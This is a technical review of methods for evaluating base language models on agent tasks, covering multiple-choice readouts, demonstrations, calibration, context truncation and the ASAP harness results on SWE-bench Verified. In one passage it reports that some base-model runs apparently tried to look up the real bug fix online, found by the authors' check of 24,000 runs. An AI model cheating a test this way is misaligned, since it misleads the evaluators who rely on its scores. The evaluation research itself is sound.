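Later work has mostly supported reading the full answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers change less than first-token choices when the wording or order of a question changes, again for post-trained models only. Reasoning models are harder to score because they write out a long train of thought before answering. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that different extraction rules can return different answers from the same output, because one rule may pick up a letter from the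 middle of the reasoning while another finds the final answer.

These findings are weak evidence against label scoring for base models. A base model has not been trained to produce polite openings or refusals, though it may have picked some up from assistant-style pages in its pre-training data. If the prompt ends in an open bracket, decoding is greedy, and the parser takes the first letter, the two readouts also agree whenever the most probable token is one of the listed letters. The rate of disagreement is then the share of questions on which the most probable token is something else, which an evaluator can count.

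### Which readout works better on agent questions

Yu and colleagues compared the readouts directly on their four-option patch questions, with ten base models that all have tens of billions of parameters or more. Their procedure for label scoring has three steps:

1. The model reads the run and all four options, and the server returns its 20 most probable next tokens.
2. The evaluator keeps the four letters, gives any missing letter a probability of zero, and divides by their sum: p̃(ℓ) = p(ℓ) / Σ p(ℓ′).
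3. The evaluator repeats this with the options rotated, so that each option appears once under each letter, and averages the four probabilities for each option. The option with the highest average wins.

The rotation is meant to cancel any preference for a letter or position. For the same reason, the whole question goes unscored if, in even one of the orders, none of the four letters is among the 20 tokens. This is cleaner than counting the question as wrong, but two models may then be scored on slightly different sets of questions.

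In another variant, the model writes up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before the evaluator reads the letter. For option-text scoring, the evaluator instead computes the BPB of each patch separately and picks the patch with the lowest value. The table below gives the ten models' average accuracy and the rank correlation between their scores and their post-trained versions' results on SWE-bench Verified. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

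| Readout | Accuracy, DeepSWE questions | Accuracy, SWE-bench Verified questions | Rank correlation, DeepSWE questions | Rank correlation, SWE-bench Verified questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option text, lowest BPB | 26.9% | 36.7% | 0.665 | 0.578 |
| Label scoring | 38.6% | 49.7% | 0.806 | 0.842 |
| Label scoring after reasoning | 41.1% | 50.4% | 0.867 | 0.903 |

With only ten models, the smaller differences between the correlations may be noise, but the difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. On the DeepSWE questions, every model scored between 26.2% and 28.3% with option-text scoring, barely above the chance level of 25%, while scores ranged from 28.7% to 50.8% with label scoring after reasoning. The two methods also ranked the models quite differently, with a correlation between them of only 0.543 on one set of questions and 0.322 on the other.

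A likely reason is that label scoring lets the model compare the patches. With all four in the prompt, its choice can depend on a single condition that differs between two of them. When the evaluator scores each patch separately, the score mostly reflects how predictable the patch's style and wording are.

Yu and colleagues also measured the BPB of the correct action alone, without comparing it to the other options. On DeepSWE runs, this had a rank correlation of 0.964 with the later results, higher than any of the multiple-choice readouts. Every model scores the same text in this measurement, so a long name or an unusual phrase makes the text harder for all of them and has little effect on their ranking. In a multiple-choice question, one model scores four different texts, so such oddities count for or against particular options. Even when scoring only the correct action, the team had to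 leave out the tool call's fixed brackets, quotation marks and field names, because their unfamiliar formatting added noise.

The effect of reasoning on scores varies. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 8.2 points on the DeepSWE questions but lowered Kimi K2's by 7.4 points on the SWE-bench Verified questions. Yu and colleagues call reasoning a modest refinement, which fits the correlations in the table. But it had a much larger effect on the correlation with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which rose from 0.547 to 0.796 for the DeepSWE questions and from 0.578 to 0.900 for the SWE-bench Verified questions.

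### Small models and early checkpoints

For much smaller models, the evidence favours scoring the option text. Luan and colleagues at Ant Group worked with 96 checkpoints of their own models, which have 1 and 2 billion parameters. They started with a readout that lists the options and compares the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on after "Answer:". They replaced it with a fill-in-the-blank format that omits the list, joins "The capital of China is" separately to "Beijing" and "Shanghai", and picks the version with the lower perplexity.

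They judged the readouts by stability, meaning how steadily a score rises during pre-training. If P is the number of pairs among n checkpoints in which the one with more training also has the higher score, Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1,

which is 1 if the score never falls and about 0 if it moves at random.

| Test | 1B model, letters | 1B model, fill-in | 2B model, letters | 2B model, fill-in |
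|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.637 | 0.845 | 0.795 | 0.834 |
| CMMLU (a Chinese counterpart) | 0.754 | 0.895 | 0.941 | 0.893 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.382 | 0.778 | 0.603 | 0.874 |

The fill-in version was more stable in five of the six cases. Averaged over all nine tests in the study, including those with written answers, the new methods raised τ from 0.423 to 0.552 for the smaller model and from 0.566 to 0.648 for the larger. For the smaller model, most of that gain came from the three multiple-choice tests.

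This is compatible with the results on patch questions. A model has to learn that "B" stands for the text next to it in a list, and a small or barely trained model may know that Beijing is the capital of China long before it can use the letter. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) reached a similar position in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running such tests. They say that smaller base models need the fill-in form, which they call unnatural, while larger ones can answer the question as written. The answers in Luan and colleagues' tests are also often a word or a phrase, so they contain less text that could distort the score than a patch does.

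Stability is a limited reason to trust a readout, though. A score can rise smoothly throughout pre-training because the model is getting better at predicting ordinary prose, and still be a poor measure of its choices as an agent. Luan and colleagues checked whether their base-model scores ranked models in the same order as the post-trained versions' scores, but only for the tests with written answers, not for the fill-in readout.

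## What do demonstrations change in a base model's score?

Demonstrations make up most of an APTBench prompt. They show the model what an answer looks like, but they may also teach it something about the task or bias it towards a particular answer letter regardless of the question.

### What a solved example contains

Each demonstration in front of the Abkhazia question gives the model four kinds of information:

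- the format of an answer, which is one letter and a closing bracket
- the permitted answers, or labels, which are the letters A to F
- the kind of input to expect, which is a query, a partial run and some tool definitions
- the link between input and answer, for example that repeating a finished search is a mistake

Only the link has much to do with choosing next steps. If the gain from demonstrations comes from the other three, the demonstrations mostly reveal an ability the model already has. If the gain comes from the link, the score partly measures how well a model learns from three examples.

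In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested different aspects of the demonstrations by damaging one at a time. They used six models, from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to the base version of GPT-3, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Prompts normally had 16 demonstrations. Five models were ordinary base models, and the sixth, MetaICL, had extra training in learning from demonstrations.

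The team scored answers in two ways. The direct method compares the probability of each answer given the question, P(y | x), as option-text scoring does. The channel method compares the probability of the question given each answer, P(x | y). In the multiple-choice tasks, the labels were the option texts, such as "Bolts" or "Screws", not letters.

| Change to the demonstrations | What it damages | Effect on the score |
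|---|---|---|
| Random answers replace the correct ones | The link | 0 to 5 points lower; on average 1.7 for multiple choice and 2.6 for classification |
| Unrelated sentences replace the questions | The kind of input | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four combinations of model and method |
| Random English words replace the answers | The labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
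| Questions appear without answers, or answers without questions | The format | Close to the score without demonstrations, or below it |

Correct answers in the demonstrations mattered least. On multiple-choice questions, demonstrations with only wrong answers gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, 97% of the usual improvement. In classification, though, they lowered the same model's score by nearly 10 points. Min and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned these tasks in pre-training and used the demonstrations to identify which task to do. Results from the kitchen robot system SayCan are consistent with this, since much of its decline without its 17 examples came from failing to end plans at the right point.

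This is partly reassuring for next-step selection because it suggests that three examples add little to a model's judgement, but the evidence is indirect. Min and colleagues used familiar kinds of question, such as sentiment and everyday science, and they warn that demonstrations may not help with a task whose logic the model hasn't already learned. Judging a long agent run could be such a task for a small base model. Their experiments also don't cover lettered options, where a wrong label in a demonstration points to a visibly bad step in the list above it.

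### When correct answers matter

Some individual effects are much larger than the averages. On one set of financial news sentences, random answers lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the question and found that the importance of correct answers varies a good deal with the set-up, including model size and how wordy the prompt template is.

The choice of examples matters too. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) tested demonstrations selected for their similarity to the test question and found that giving them random answers clearly lowered the score on almost every dataset. This is probably because a model copies the answer from an example that closely resembles the question.

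With agent questions, a demonstration can easily resemble the test question by accident, because two APTBench questions cut from the same research run share most of their text. For example, if the Abkhazia run cut after step 2 were a demonstration for the same run cut after step 1, it would contain the second search, which is the correct answer to the test question. Evaluators should therefore take demonstrations from different tasks, and preferably from different projects for coding questions.

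### Preferences for a label or an order

In 2021 Tony Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was biased towards the label that appeared most often in the demonstrations and the label of the last one, and tended to repeat them in its answers. Around the same time, Yao Lu and colleagues found that reordering a few demonstrations could move a model's score from nearly the best known result to the level of random guessing. An order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so evaluators couldn't use one order for every model.

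Three demonstrations can't be balanced across six letters. In the example prompt for the Abkhazia question, the demonstrations' answers are B, F and A. A has the advantage of coming last, while C, E and the correct option, D, never appear as answers.

If the correct answers in the test are spread evenly over the letters, this kind of bias pulls scores towards chance. Suppose a preference for one letter decides the answer on a share s of the questions, and the model's accuracy on the rest is a. With m options, the expected score is

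(1 − s)a + s/m.

A model that would otherwise score 60% but defaults to its preferred letter on 30% of six-option questions would score 47%. A model with 47% accuracy and no such preference would get the same score, although the first model is better at selecting next steps. Counting how often each model chose each letter would help distinguish the two, but Qin and colleagues don't report these counts. Two of the smallest models they tested, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM-3B, both scored 17.01% on questions about installation errors. Their scores would match if both models always chose the same letter, but with only 147 questions the match could easily be a coincidence.

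An evaluator can reduce the effect of a model's preference for particular answer letters by shuffling the options within the demonstrations and reordering the demonstrations for each question. Any preference then varies from question to question, so it still adds noise but doesn't favour one letter throughout the test.

Balanced examples don't always remove a preference for one answer, even in recent models. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether three post-trained models could identify a particular kind of verb expression. Without demonstrations, the models tended to answer "no" every time. A few-shot prompt with one positive and one negative example for each of several verbs largely fixed this. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 14B then got about 85% right, but Llama 3.1 8B said "yes" too often. It recognised 87.8%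 of the real expressions but correctly rejected only 51.0% and 61.2% of two kinds of negative test items.

### Calibration with an empty question

Zhao and colleagues' remedy was to measure the bias and divide it out. Applied to label scoring, it works as follows:

1. Keep the demonstrations and replace the test question with a text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label after this empty prompt, u₀. Since there is nothing to answer, any preference must come from the demonstrations, the format or the model's own habits.
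3. Divide each label's probability after the real prompt, u, by its probability after the empty one, and choose the label with the largest result:

ℓ̂ = argmax p(ℓ | u) / p(ℓ | u₀).

Suppose the question about the date-parsing bug follows three demonstrations with the answers C, A and A. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column rescales the ratios so they add up to 1.

| Option | After the real question | After the empty question | Ratio | Calibrated probability |
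|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Submit the work | **0.40** | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| B. Add a check for an empty string (the key) | 0.32 | 0.20 | **1.60** | **0.37** |
| C. List the files again | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| D. Delete the test | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Ordinary label scoring picks A, which has a probability of 0.40. But the model assigns A a probability of 0.50 even when there is no question. Adding the real question lowers A's probability and raises only B's, so calibration picks B.

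Taking logarithms turns the division into the subtraction that Holtzman and colleagues use to correct for an option's wording. Unlike Holtzman and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues leave the demonstrations in the neutral prompt, so their correction includes the demonstrations' influence.

Calibration becomes unreliable when the model assigns a label very little probability on the empty prompt. If D's probability there were only 0.02 in the example, its ratio would rise to 5 and calibration would pick D, the option that deletes the test. Zhao and colleagues averaged over several empty texts, which makes this error less likely.

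When agent questions are long, the empty prompt could also exaggerate the effect of the last label, and dividing by it would then overcorrect. In the empty prompt, the last demonstration's answer is only a few words before the place where the model must answer, but in the real prompt a run of 10,000 tokens or more may separate them. An evaluator could keep the real run and blank out only the options, but this requires an extra pass for every question, whereas one empty prompt works for all questions with the same demonstrations.

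If the demonstrations give the model a stable preference for one letter, the rotation that Yu and colleagues use would cancel that too, but it requires four passes for each four-option question.

### Scores with and without demonstrations

Recent comparisons suggest that base models gain more from demonstrations than post-trained models do. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text with zero, four and eight demonstrations. Some base models gained ten points or more, while instruction-tuned models gained little and occasionally got worse. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only base model, more than doubled when Luan and colleagues added demonstrations to their plain layout.

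The benefit also depends on the model's size, which could distort a ranking. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores. Similarly, in *GRAD* (2025), which trains a model to write demonstrations for each question, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained a lot on questions similar to the training data, while on less similar questions smaller models did better without demonstrations. A few-shot test may therefore widen the gap between a large model and a small one, partly because the large model makes better use of the demonstrations.

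Demonstrations can also discourage reasoning. *DeepSEA* (2026), which presents a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that three demonstrations improved most models' question answering and summaries but lowered scores in maths and science. The suspected cause is that the examples gave only final answers, so the models answered immediately instead of working through the problem. APTBench's demonstrations also give the answer letter right after the options. For a base model to reason before answering, the test would need either worked reasoning in the examples, which makes them longer, or a separate reasoning stage like the one Yu and colleagues tried.

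There is less agreement about how many examples to use. Min and colleagues saw clear gains with four demonstrations but little further improvement beyond eight, and *FewMMBench* found no consistent gain from using eight instead of four. By contrast, *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found higher accuracy with 16 demonstrations than with one in all 16 combinations of model and task. Diffusion models fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, so this result may not carry over to ordinary base models. The study's design is still worth copying, because it keeps the test question the same as the prompt grows from one demonstration to two, four, eight and 16, so differences between test questions can't explain a change in the score. Each longer prompt also keeps the earlier examples.

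In 2024 a Google DeepMind team reported large gains on many tasks from giving Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. This is rarely practical for agent questions, since 100 demonstrations of 16,000 tokens each would take up 1.6 million tokens.

Large base models may not need solved examples when they are tested with label scoring. Yu and colleagues put no solved questions before their patch questions, and the ten base models they tested still scored well above chance on average. The evaluator reads the model's probabilities for the answer letters directly, so the model doesn't need examples to show that it should answer with a letter.

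The recorded run can act as a kind of demonstration because it contains earlier tool calls in the right format. Yu and colleagues suggest this may explain why leaving the tool call's fixed formatting out of the likelihood score helped most on SWE-bench Verified runs, where the decisive step often comes early and the model has seen few previous calls. The ASAP framework, from *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, relies on the same effect when it starts a base model's log with a few recorded steps. However, a run doesn't show how to answer a multiple-choice question, so an evaluator who reads generated text has a stronger reason to include solved questions.

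### What three long demonstrations cost

A language model's context window limits how many tokens it can process at once. Demonstrations for a school science question take up a tiny part of it. In APTBench, many contexts exceed 16K tokens, and Qin and colleagues note that demonstrations make the prompts substantially longer. They list lengths of 4K to 16K tokens for questions about the next research step and 32K to 128K for questions about the next step in fixing a bug, but don't say whether these include the demonstrations. The questions about finished reports have two demonstrations instead of the usual three, probably because each option is a whole report.

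Let Q be the length of the question, D the average length of a demonstration, k the number of demonstrations and W the context window. The prompt fits if

Q + kD ≤ W.

If each demonstration is as long as the question, the limit becomes Q ≤ W/(k + 1). In a 128K window, three demonstrations leave room for a question of at most 32K, and two leave room for about 43K. In a 32K window, three demonstrations leave room for at most 8K. These figures don't include space for the answer, so the real limits are slightly lower.

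When a prompt is too long, Qin and colleagues "truncate the input from the head and tail part". This could mean that they remove text from both ends, or that they keep both ends and remove the middle, which would leave very different prompts. The table shows what would remain in a 128K window under each reading if the three demonstrations and the question were all the same length and the program treated both ends equally.

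| Length of each part | Whole prompt | Left after removing both ends | Left after removing the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 64K | Everything; no cut needed | Everything; no cut needed |
| 32K | 128K | Everything, with no room for an answer | Everything, with no room for an answer |
| 64K | 256K | Demonstrations 2 and 3, but no question | Demonstration 1 and the whole question |
| 128K | 512K | Half of demonstration 2 and half of demonstration 3 | Half of demonstration 1 and the second half of the question |

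Removing both ends would make the test meaningless, because the model would never see the options or the final open bracket. Removing the middle is much safer. At 64K, it only turns a three-shot question into a one-shot question. At 128K, the model sees the options but not the start of the run, which includes the bug report, and the remaining half of the demonstration has no answer.

Judging by the published scores, truncation probably leaves the end of the prompt intact. Qwen3-1.7B, which has a 32K window, wrote exactly the right next command for 17.84% of the bug-fixing questions, whose listed lengths start at 32K. It could hardly have done this without seeing the request for a command, which comes at the end of the prompt. This is only an inference, because the instructions in Qin and colleagues' repository don't describe truncation. They use one inference program for the largest models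 and another for most of the rest. It is worth checking the script for the model being tested, since two models could receive different parts of the same question.

Yu and colleagues drop prompts that are too long, so that no model answers a truncated question. Dropping them also changes the test, because the longest runs tend to have the most exploration. They therefore compare models only on the cases that every model completed.

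Shorter demonstrations would save most of the space. A made-up run of two steps could show the answer format and the letters in a few hundred tokens, and Min and colleagues' results suggest that the format and letters account for much of the benefit. But such a run would look unlike a real 30K-token run, and unfamiliar inputs lowered scores by up to 16 points in the same experiments. An evaluator would have to test whether the space saved is worth any drop in score.

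### The comparison that APTBench lacks

The APTBench paper reports no zero-shot run and no ablation over the number of demonstrations, so its results don't show how much the demonstrations raise each model's score or whether the models would rank in the same order without them.

One of Qin and colleagues' main conclusions is that agent abilities emerge only above a certain model size. Their evidence includes jumps in score between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, from 35.47% to 71.85% on installation plans and from 17.01% to 61.90% on installation errors. They may be right, but the smaller model could also be worse at using demonstrations, more biased toward a particular answer letter, or more affected by truncation. Each of these would lower its score even if both models were equally good at planning.

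The 1,031 questions about the next research step would suit a test of what demonstrations change, because they are among the shorter ones. Even at 16K each, a question and three demonstrations fill half of a 128K window. An evaluator could run every question with zero, one, two and three demonstrations, using label scoring so that the zero-shot answers remain readable. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design with small models on ordinary multiple-choice tests, averaging over three draws of demonstrations and limiting their number so that every prompt fits. With three draws, the APTBench version would need about 10,300 prompts per model, since the zero-shot run needs no repeats. If Qwen3-4B kept its lead over Qwen3-1.7B without demonstrations, the lead could not be due mainly to a difference in how well the two models use examples.

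## Can demonstrations make a base model act as an agent?

A base model can also continue a recorded run from its opening steps, issuing real commands and getting real results. In tests from October 2026, six base models working this way fixed between 4% and 39% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The opening steps helped, but the text format of the log mattered more. Two of the models solved about a quarter of a sample of tasks without any steps from a recorded run.

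### Earlier attempts

In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tried to run gpt-4-base, the pre-trained version of GPT-4, as an agent. METR put a demonstration of agent behaviour in the prompt and used a simple harness with only Bash and Python tools. The 195 tasks included programming puzzles, faulty servers and research questions. The base model scored 5% (±2), while a post-trained GPT-4 scored 30% (±6) in the same harness. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and do basic agent work before they judge what it can do.

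METR had spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, and expected a better one to narrow the gap. The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap, because for some kinds of task METR kept only those on which an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had at least some success.

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than one demonstration helps. It gave models up to 512 complete episodes of expert behaviour, in prompts of up to a million tokens. The tasks were small and interactive, such as tic-tac-toe, chess, crosswords, finding a target on a grid and making a simulated cheetah run. In most cases the number of episodes made little difference. However, the Gemini models improved steadily on the grid task when they received the grid as coordinates, and two of OpenAI's o1 models reached expert level at tic-tac-toe with 256 episodes. On the cheetah task, using more than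 two episodes lowered scores.

When the test episode was identical to the one in the prompt, all but one of the models copied it well, so they could at least read the demonstrations. But these were post-trained models from 2024, which could already take turns and answer in a requested format. A base model has to learn that from the prompt too, so the first demonstration may help it much more than it helped these models.

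### How ASAP works

ASAP, a framework by Qin and colleagues, treats an agent run as a document for the base model to continue, with no system message or chat template (the markers that separate the speakers in a conversation). Each step starts with the Markdown heading "Thinking", followed by free text, a command in XML tags, and the command's output in another pair of tags. The team chose this layout because it resembles logs that are common in pre-training data.

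For the date-parsing bug, a run would go like this:

1. The log opens with the bug report and three steps from a post-trained model's run on the same bug. These might list the project's files, search for the date-parsing function and open the file that contains it.
2. The harness adds the heading "Thinking", and the base model writes on from there. It produces a thought and a command in one go, with a limit of 2,048 tokens.
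3. Generation stops when the model closes the command's tag. The model therefore has no chance to make up the output.
4. The harness runs the command, adds the real output to the log and goes back to step 2.
5. The run ends when the model submits its work, reaches 30 steps or gets stuck in a loop.

The harness intervenes in two situations. If the model submits before changing any source file, the harness rejects the submission the first time and adds a hint that at least one file needs an edit. It accepts a second such submission, which fails. If the model repeats an action without making progress, the harness skips the repeat and suggests a different approach. If this happens again, it ends the run. Neither hint contains anything about the particular bug.

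For each task, every base model gets the same three borrowed steps, taken from one randomly chosen run by Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7. Qin and colleagues checked that these steps don't contain the fix.

### What six base models solved

Each model attempted every task eight times. The results include pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

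pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. A task solved in two of eight attempts counts as 25% towards pass@1, about 79% towards pass@4 and 100% towards pass@8.

The table gives results for SWE-bench Verified in two adapted harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and for Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) in one harness each. All figures are percentages except the number of tasks solved every time, which is out of 500.

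| Base model | SWE-agent, pass@1 | SWE-agent, pass@8 | SWE-agent, tasks solved all 8 times | OpenHands, pass@1 | Terminal-Bench, pass@1 | BrowseComp-Plus, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 59.40 | 82 | 37.52 | 25.84 | 29.44 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 56.20 | 67 | 39.23 | 26.69 | 26.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 46.60 | 16 | 32.95 | 19.80 | 20.53 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 41.40 | 4 | 19.73 | 16.01 | 23.34 |
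| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 24.20 | 0 | 4.00 | 13.76 | 17.36 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 23.00 | 0 | 4.67 | 12.50 | 14.64 |

These scores differ enough to rank the models, which would be impossible if every model scored zero. The two coding harnesses rank them almost identically, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, and only models with adjacent ranks swap places. The weaker models can also solve more tasks than their pass@1 suggests. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved nearly a quarter of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but solved none of them in all eight.

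A model with network access could have looked up the real fix online. Qin and colleagues searched the commands from 24,000 runs for signs of this and found only 17 runs in which the model seemed to try.

The logs also show how each model fails. On a sample of 100 tasks, MiMo-V2.5 finished about a third of its runs without a patch, often after long and repetitive exploration, but 63.3% of the patches it submitted were correct. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B finished about a quarter of its runs without a patch, but only 43.6% of its patches were correct, and the failed ones tended to be larger and to break other things. A multiple-choice question that offers four patches would probably miss MiMo's main weakness, because the model wouldn't have to decide when to stop exploring.

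### Format against borrowed steps

Qin and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the same sample of 100 tasks, with three runs each in SWE-agent. The combined format has the same scores in their format test and their test of three borrowed steps, so the other formats presumably also had three borrowed steps.

| Format of the log | Borrowed steps | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 |
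|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 3 | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 3 | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 3 | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 3 | 33.00% | 42.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 1 | 27.67% | 32.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 0 | 24.00% | 28.00% |

Format had a much larger effect than demonstrations. Switching from JSON to Markdown and XML added nearly 29 points to Qwen's score, while demonstrating three borrowed steps added 9. Qwen did far worse with three demonstrated steps in JSON than with none in Markdown and XML. In JSON, one missing bracket or unescaped quotation mark can make the whole step invalid, and code contains many quotation marks.

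MiMo-V2.5 stayed ahead of Qwen however many borrowed steps they were given, but its lead grew from 4 points with none to 9 with three. Qin and colleagues take the consistent order as a sign that borrowed steps bring out ability without changing the comparison. However, a shift this large could probably reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

The gaps are also uncertain. With 100 tasks and three runs of each, the standard error of each score is roughly 2.5 to 5 points, depending on how similar the three runs of a task are, so a 4-point lead could easily be luck. On all 500 tasks, MiMo led by only 3.5 points in SWE-agent and trailed by 1.7 in OpenHands, so this pair of models is a weak test of whether rankings hold.

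### Do the borrowed steps give away part of the task?

The borrowed steps come from a run on the same task, so they can give the base model information about the task as well as show it the format. In the date-parsing example, the model starts with the faulty file already open. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the steps provide "lightweight task navigation" and may open relevant files. They used only three steps because some longer openings began to reveal parts of the fix.

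Their figures suggest that the steps convey more than the layout. A single step already shows the heading, the tags and a command's output, so if only layout mattered, the first step should bring most of the gain. It brought less than 4 points of Qwen's 9-point gain and 4 of MiMo's 14. But seeing the pattern three times may also make it easier to continue, so this isn't conclusive.

When GLM-5.3-Flash supplied new openings for the same 100 tasks, pass@1 rose from 33.00% to 34.00% for Qwen and from 42.00% to 44.33% for MiMo. The scores evidently don't depend on one set of openings. But two competent agents given the same bug report will probably look at the same files, so both sets may give away about the same amount of information.

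Models that can already use the format offer a cleaner test. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a stronger post-trained model begin a SWE-bench Verified task and a weaker one finish it. In one condition, the weaker model received the full record of the earlier steps along with any file edits. In another, it received only the edits and a note that someone else had worked on the task. The table gives the results for early handovers.

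| Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker model alone | With the edits only | With the edits and the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.5% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | 77.2% | 82.3% |

The record added another 3 to 5 points beyond the gain from the edits. Both weaker models already knew how to call tools, so the record must have carried useful information about the task. The comparison overstates what ASAP's three steps could do, because even the early handovers came when the shortest 5 to 15% of the stronger model's runs had already finished. By then the stronger model had probably done much more than explore.

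Weak models may gain the most from starting with the right file already open. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a language model judged where failed SWE-bench runs first went wrong. More than half of Nemotron-3 30B's failures came from not finding the right file. When two stronger models failed, they had usually found the right lines but written a faulty patch. ASAP's prefix test covered only its two best base models, so it can't show whether weaker ones depend more on the steps supplied in the prefix.

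The missing control would open with steps from a different task. Three steps from an unrelated project would show the model the layout without revealing anything about the bug. The gain over a prompt with no steps would then measure the value of the format, and any further gain from same-task steps would measure the value of the information. Until someone runs this control, the scores without borrowed steps are the safer guide to what a base model can do on its own.

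### Learning the interface and learning the task

Qin and colleagues also used ASAP to follow one of their own models, with about 30 billion parameters, through five stages of pre-training. The first stage was general. The second added question-and-answer and instruction data but no agent runs. The third introduced text resembling agent runs and lengthened the training inputs from 8K to 32K tokens. The last two lengthened them to 128K and then 256K.

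During the second stage, the model learned to operate the harness. The share of turns the harness could read rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. Even so, the model solved only 10.15% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and just over a third of its runs produced a patch that could be applied.

After the third stage, the model solved 27.30%, and nearly two thirds of its runs produced an applicable patch. It also ran tests more often and got stuck in loops less. Since the format was already almost perfect, most of this improvement must come from how the model worked. Some of it may come from training on longer inputs rather than on agent runs, because the earlier checkpoint had trained only on 8K inputs and an agent's log soon exceeds that. The last two stages added little, raising the share solved to 30.65%.

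Ordinary benchmarks showed little of this progress. Over the last third of the third stage, pass@1 rose by 4.35 points while the team's average over its usual knowledge, maths, reasoning and code tests rose by 0.09. In the second stage, which was designed to improve those tests, the average rose by 2.31 points and pass@1 by only 0.73.

To test whether the ranking would hold after some post-training, the team fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran them in the ordinary SWE-agent harness.

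| Model | Base model in ASAP, pass@1 | After fine-tuning, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 37.47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 19.60% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 18.70% |

The order of the models stayed the same, but Qin and colleagues treat this only as a consistency check because there were just four models and two were almost tied. The two weak models gained about 12 points each and the two stronger ones about 3. A short round of fine-tuning probably didn't improve the weak models' bug-fixing ability much, so ASAP may have underrated them because they were less adapted to working as agents.

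Full post-training can add much more. MiMo-V2.5 went from 37.70% to 74.00%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 34.23% to 49.40%. Both post-trained versions were about twice as likely to revise their code after a failed test. The comparison isn't exact, since the post-trained models ran in the unmodified harness, but demonstrations of the first three steps could hardly show a model how to recover from a failed test.

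### Why another team found almost nothing

Qin and colleagues wrote in the APTBench paper, a year before ASAP, that running base models on multi-turn agent tasks from start to finish "is not feasible". In October 2026, the month ASAP appeared, Yu and colleagues similarly described pass@k for base models in such runs as near zero. Five of the six base models they ran on SWE-bench Verified solved nothing.

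The two teams' results differ much less than their statements do. The sixth model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is the only one that both teams ran from start to finish. It scored 20.2% in Yu and colleagues' harness and 24.00% in ASAP with no borrowed steps. The second figure comes from only 100 tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. Both teams found that this base model could work as an agent from a bare task description.

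The disagreement is therefore about whether the Qwen model is a special case because of agent-formatted text in its training, as Yu and colleagues suspect. The model card gives this some support. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, describes it as "pre-trained only" but says it trained the markers of its chat format to make later fine-tuning easier. However, on the page for the 9-billion-parameter version, a user points out that the card also lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training" and asks Qwen which is true.

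In ASAP, even Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B solved some tasks with three borrowed steps, which makes it harder to dismiss the others. The harness is a more likely explanation for most of the zeros. If a model writes a readable action with probability p at each turn, and one unreadable action ends the run, its chance of getting through n turns is pⁿ. The table shows this chance for 20 turns, using rates from different trials by the two teams.

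| Share of actions or turns the harness could read | Where the rate comes from | Chance of 20 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yu and colleagues, with the start of a tool call supplied | About 1 in a million |
| 80% | Yu and colleagues, after raising the output limit to 1,024 tokens | 1.2% |
| 88.81% | Qin and colleagues' own model after stage 1 | 9.3% |
| 99.41% | The same model after stage 2 | 88.8% |

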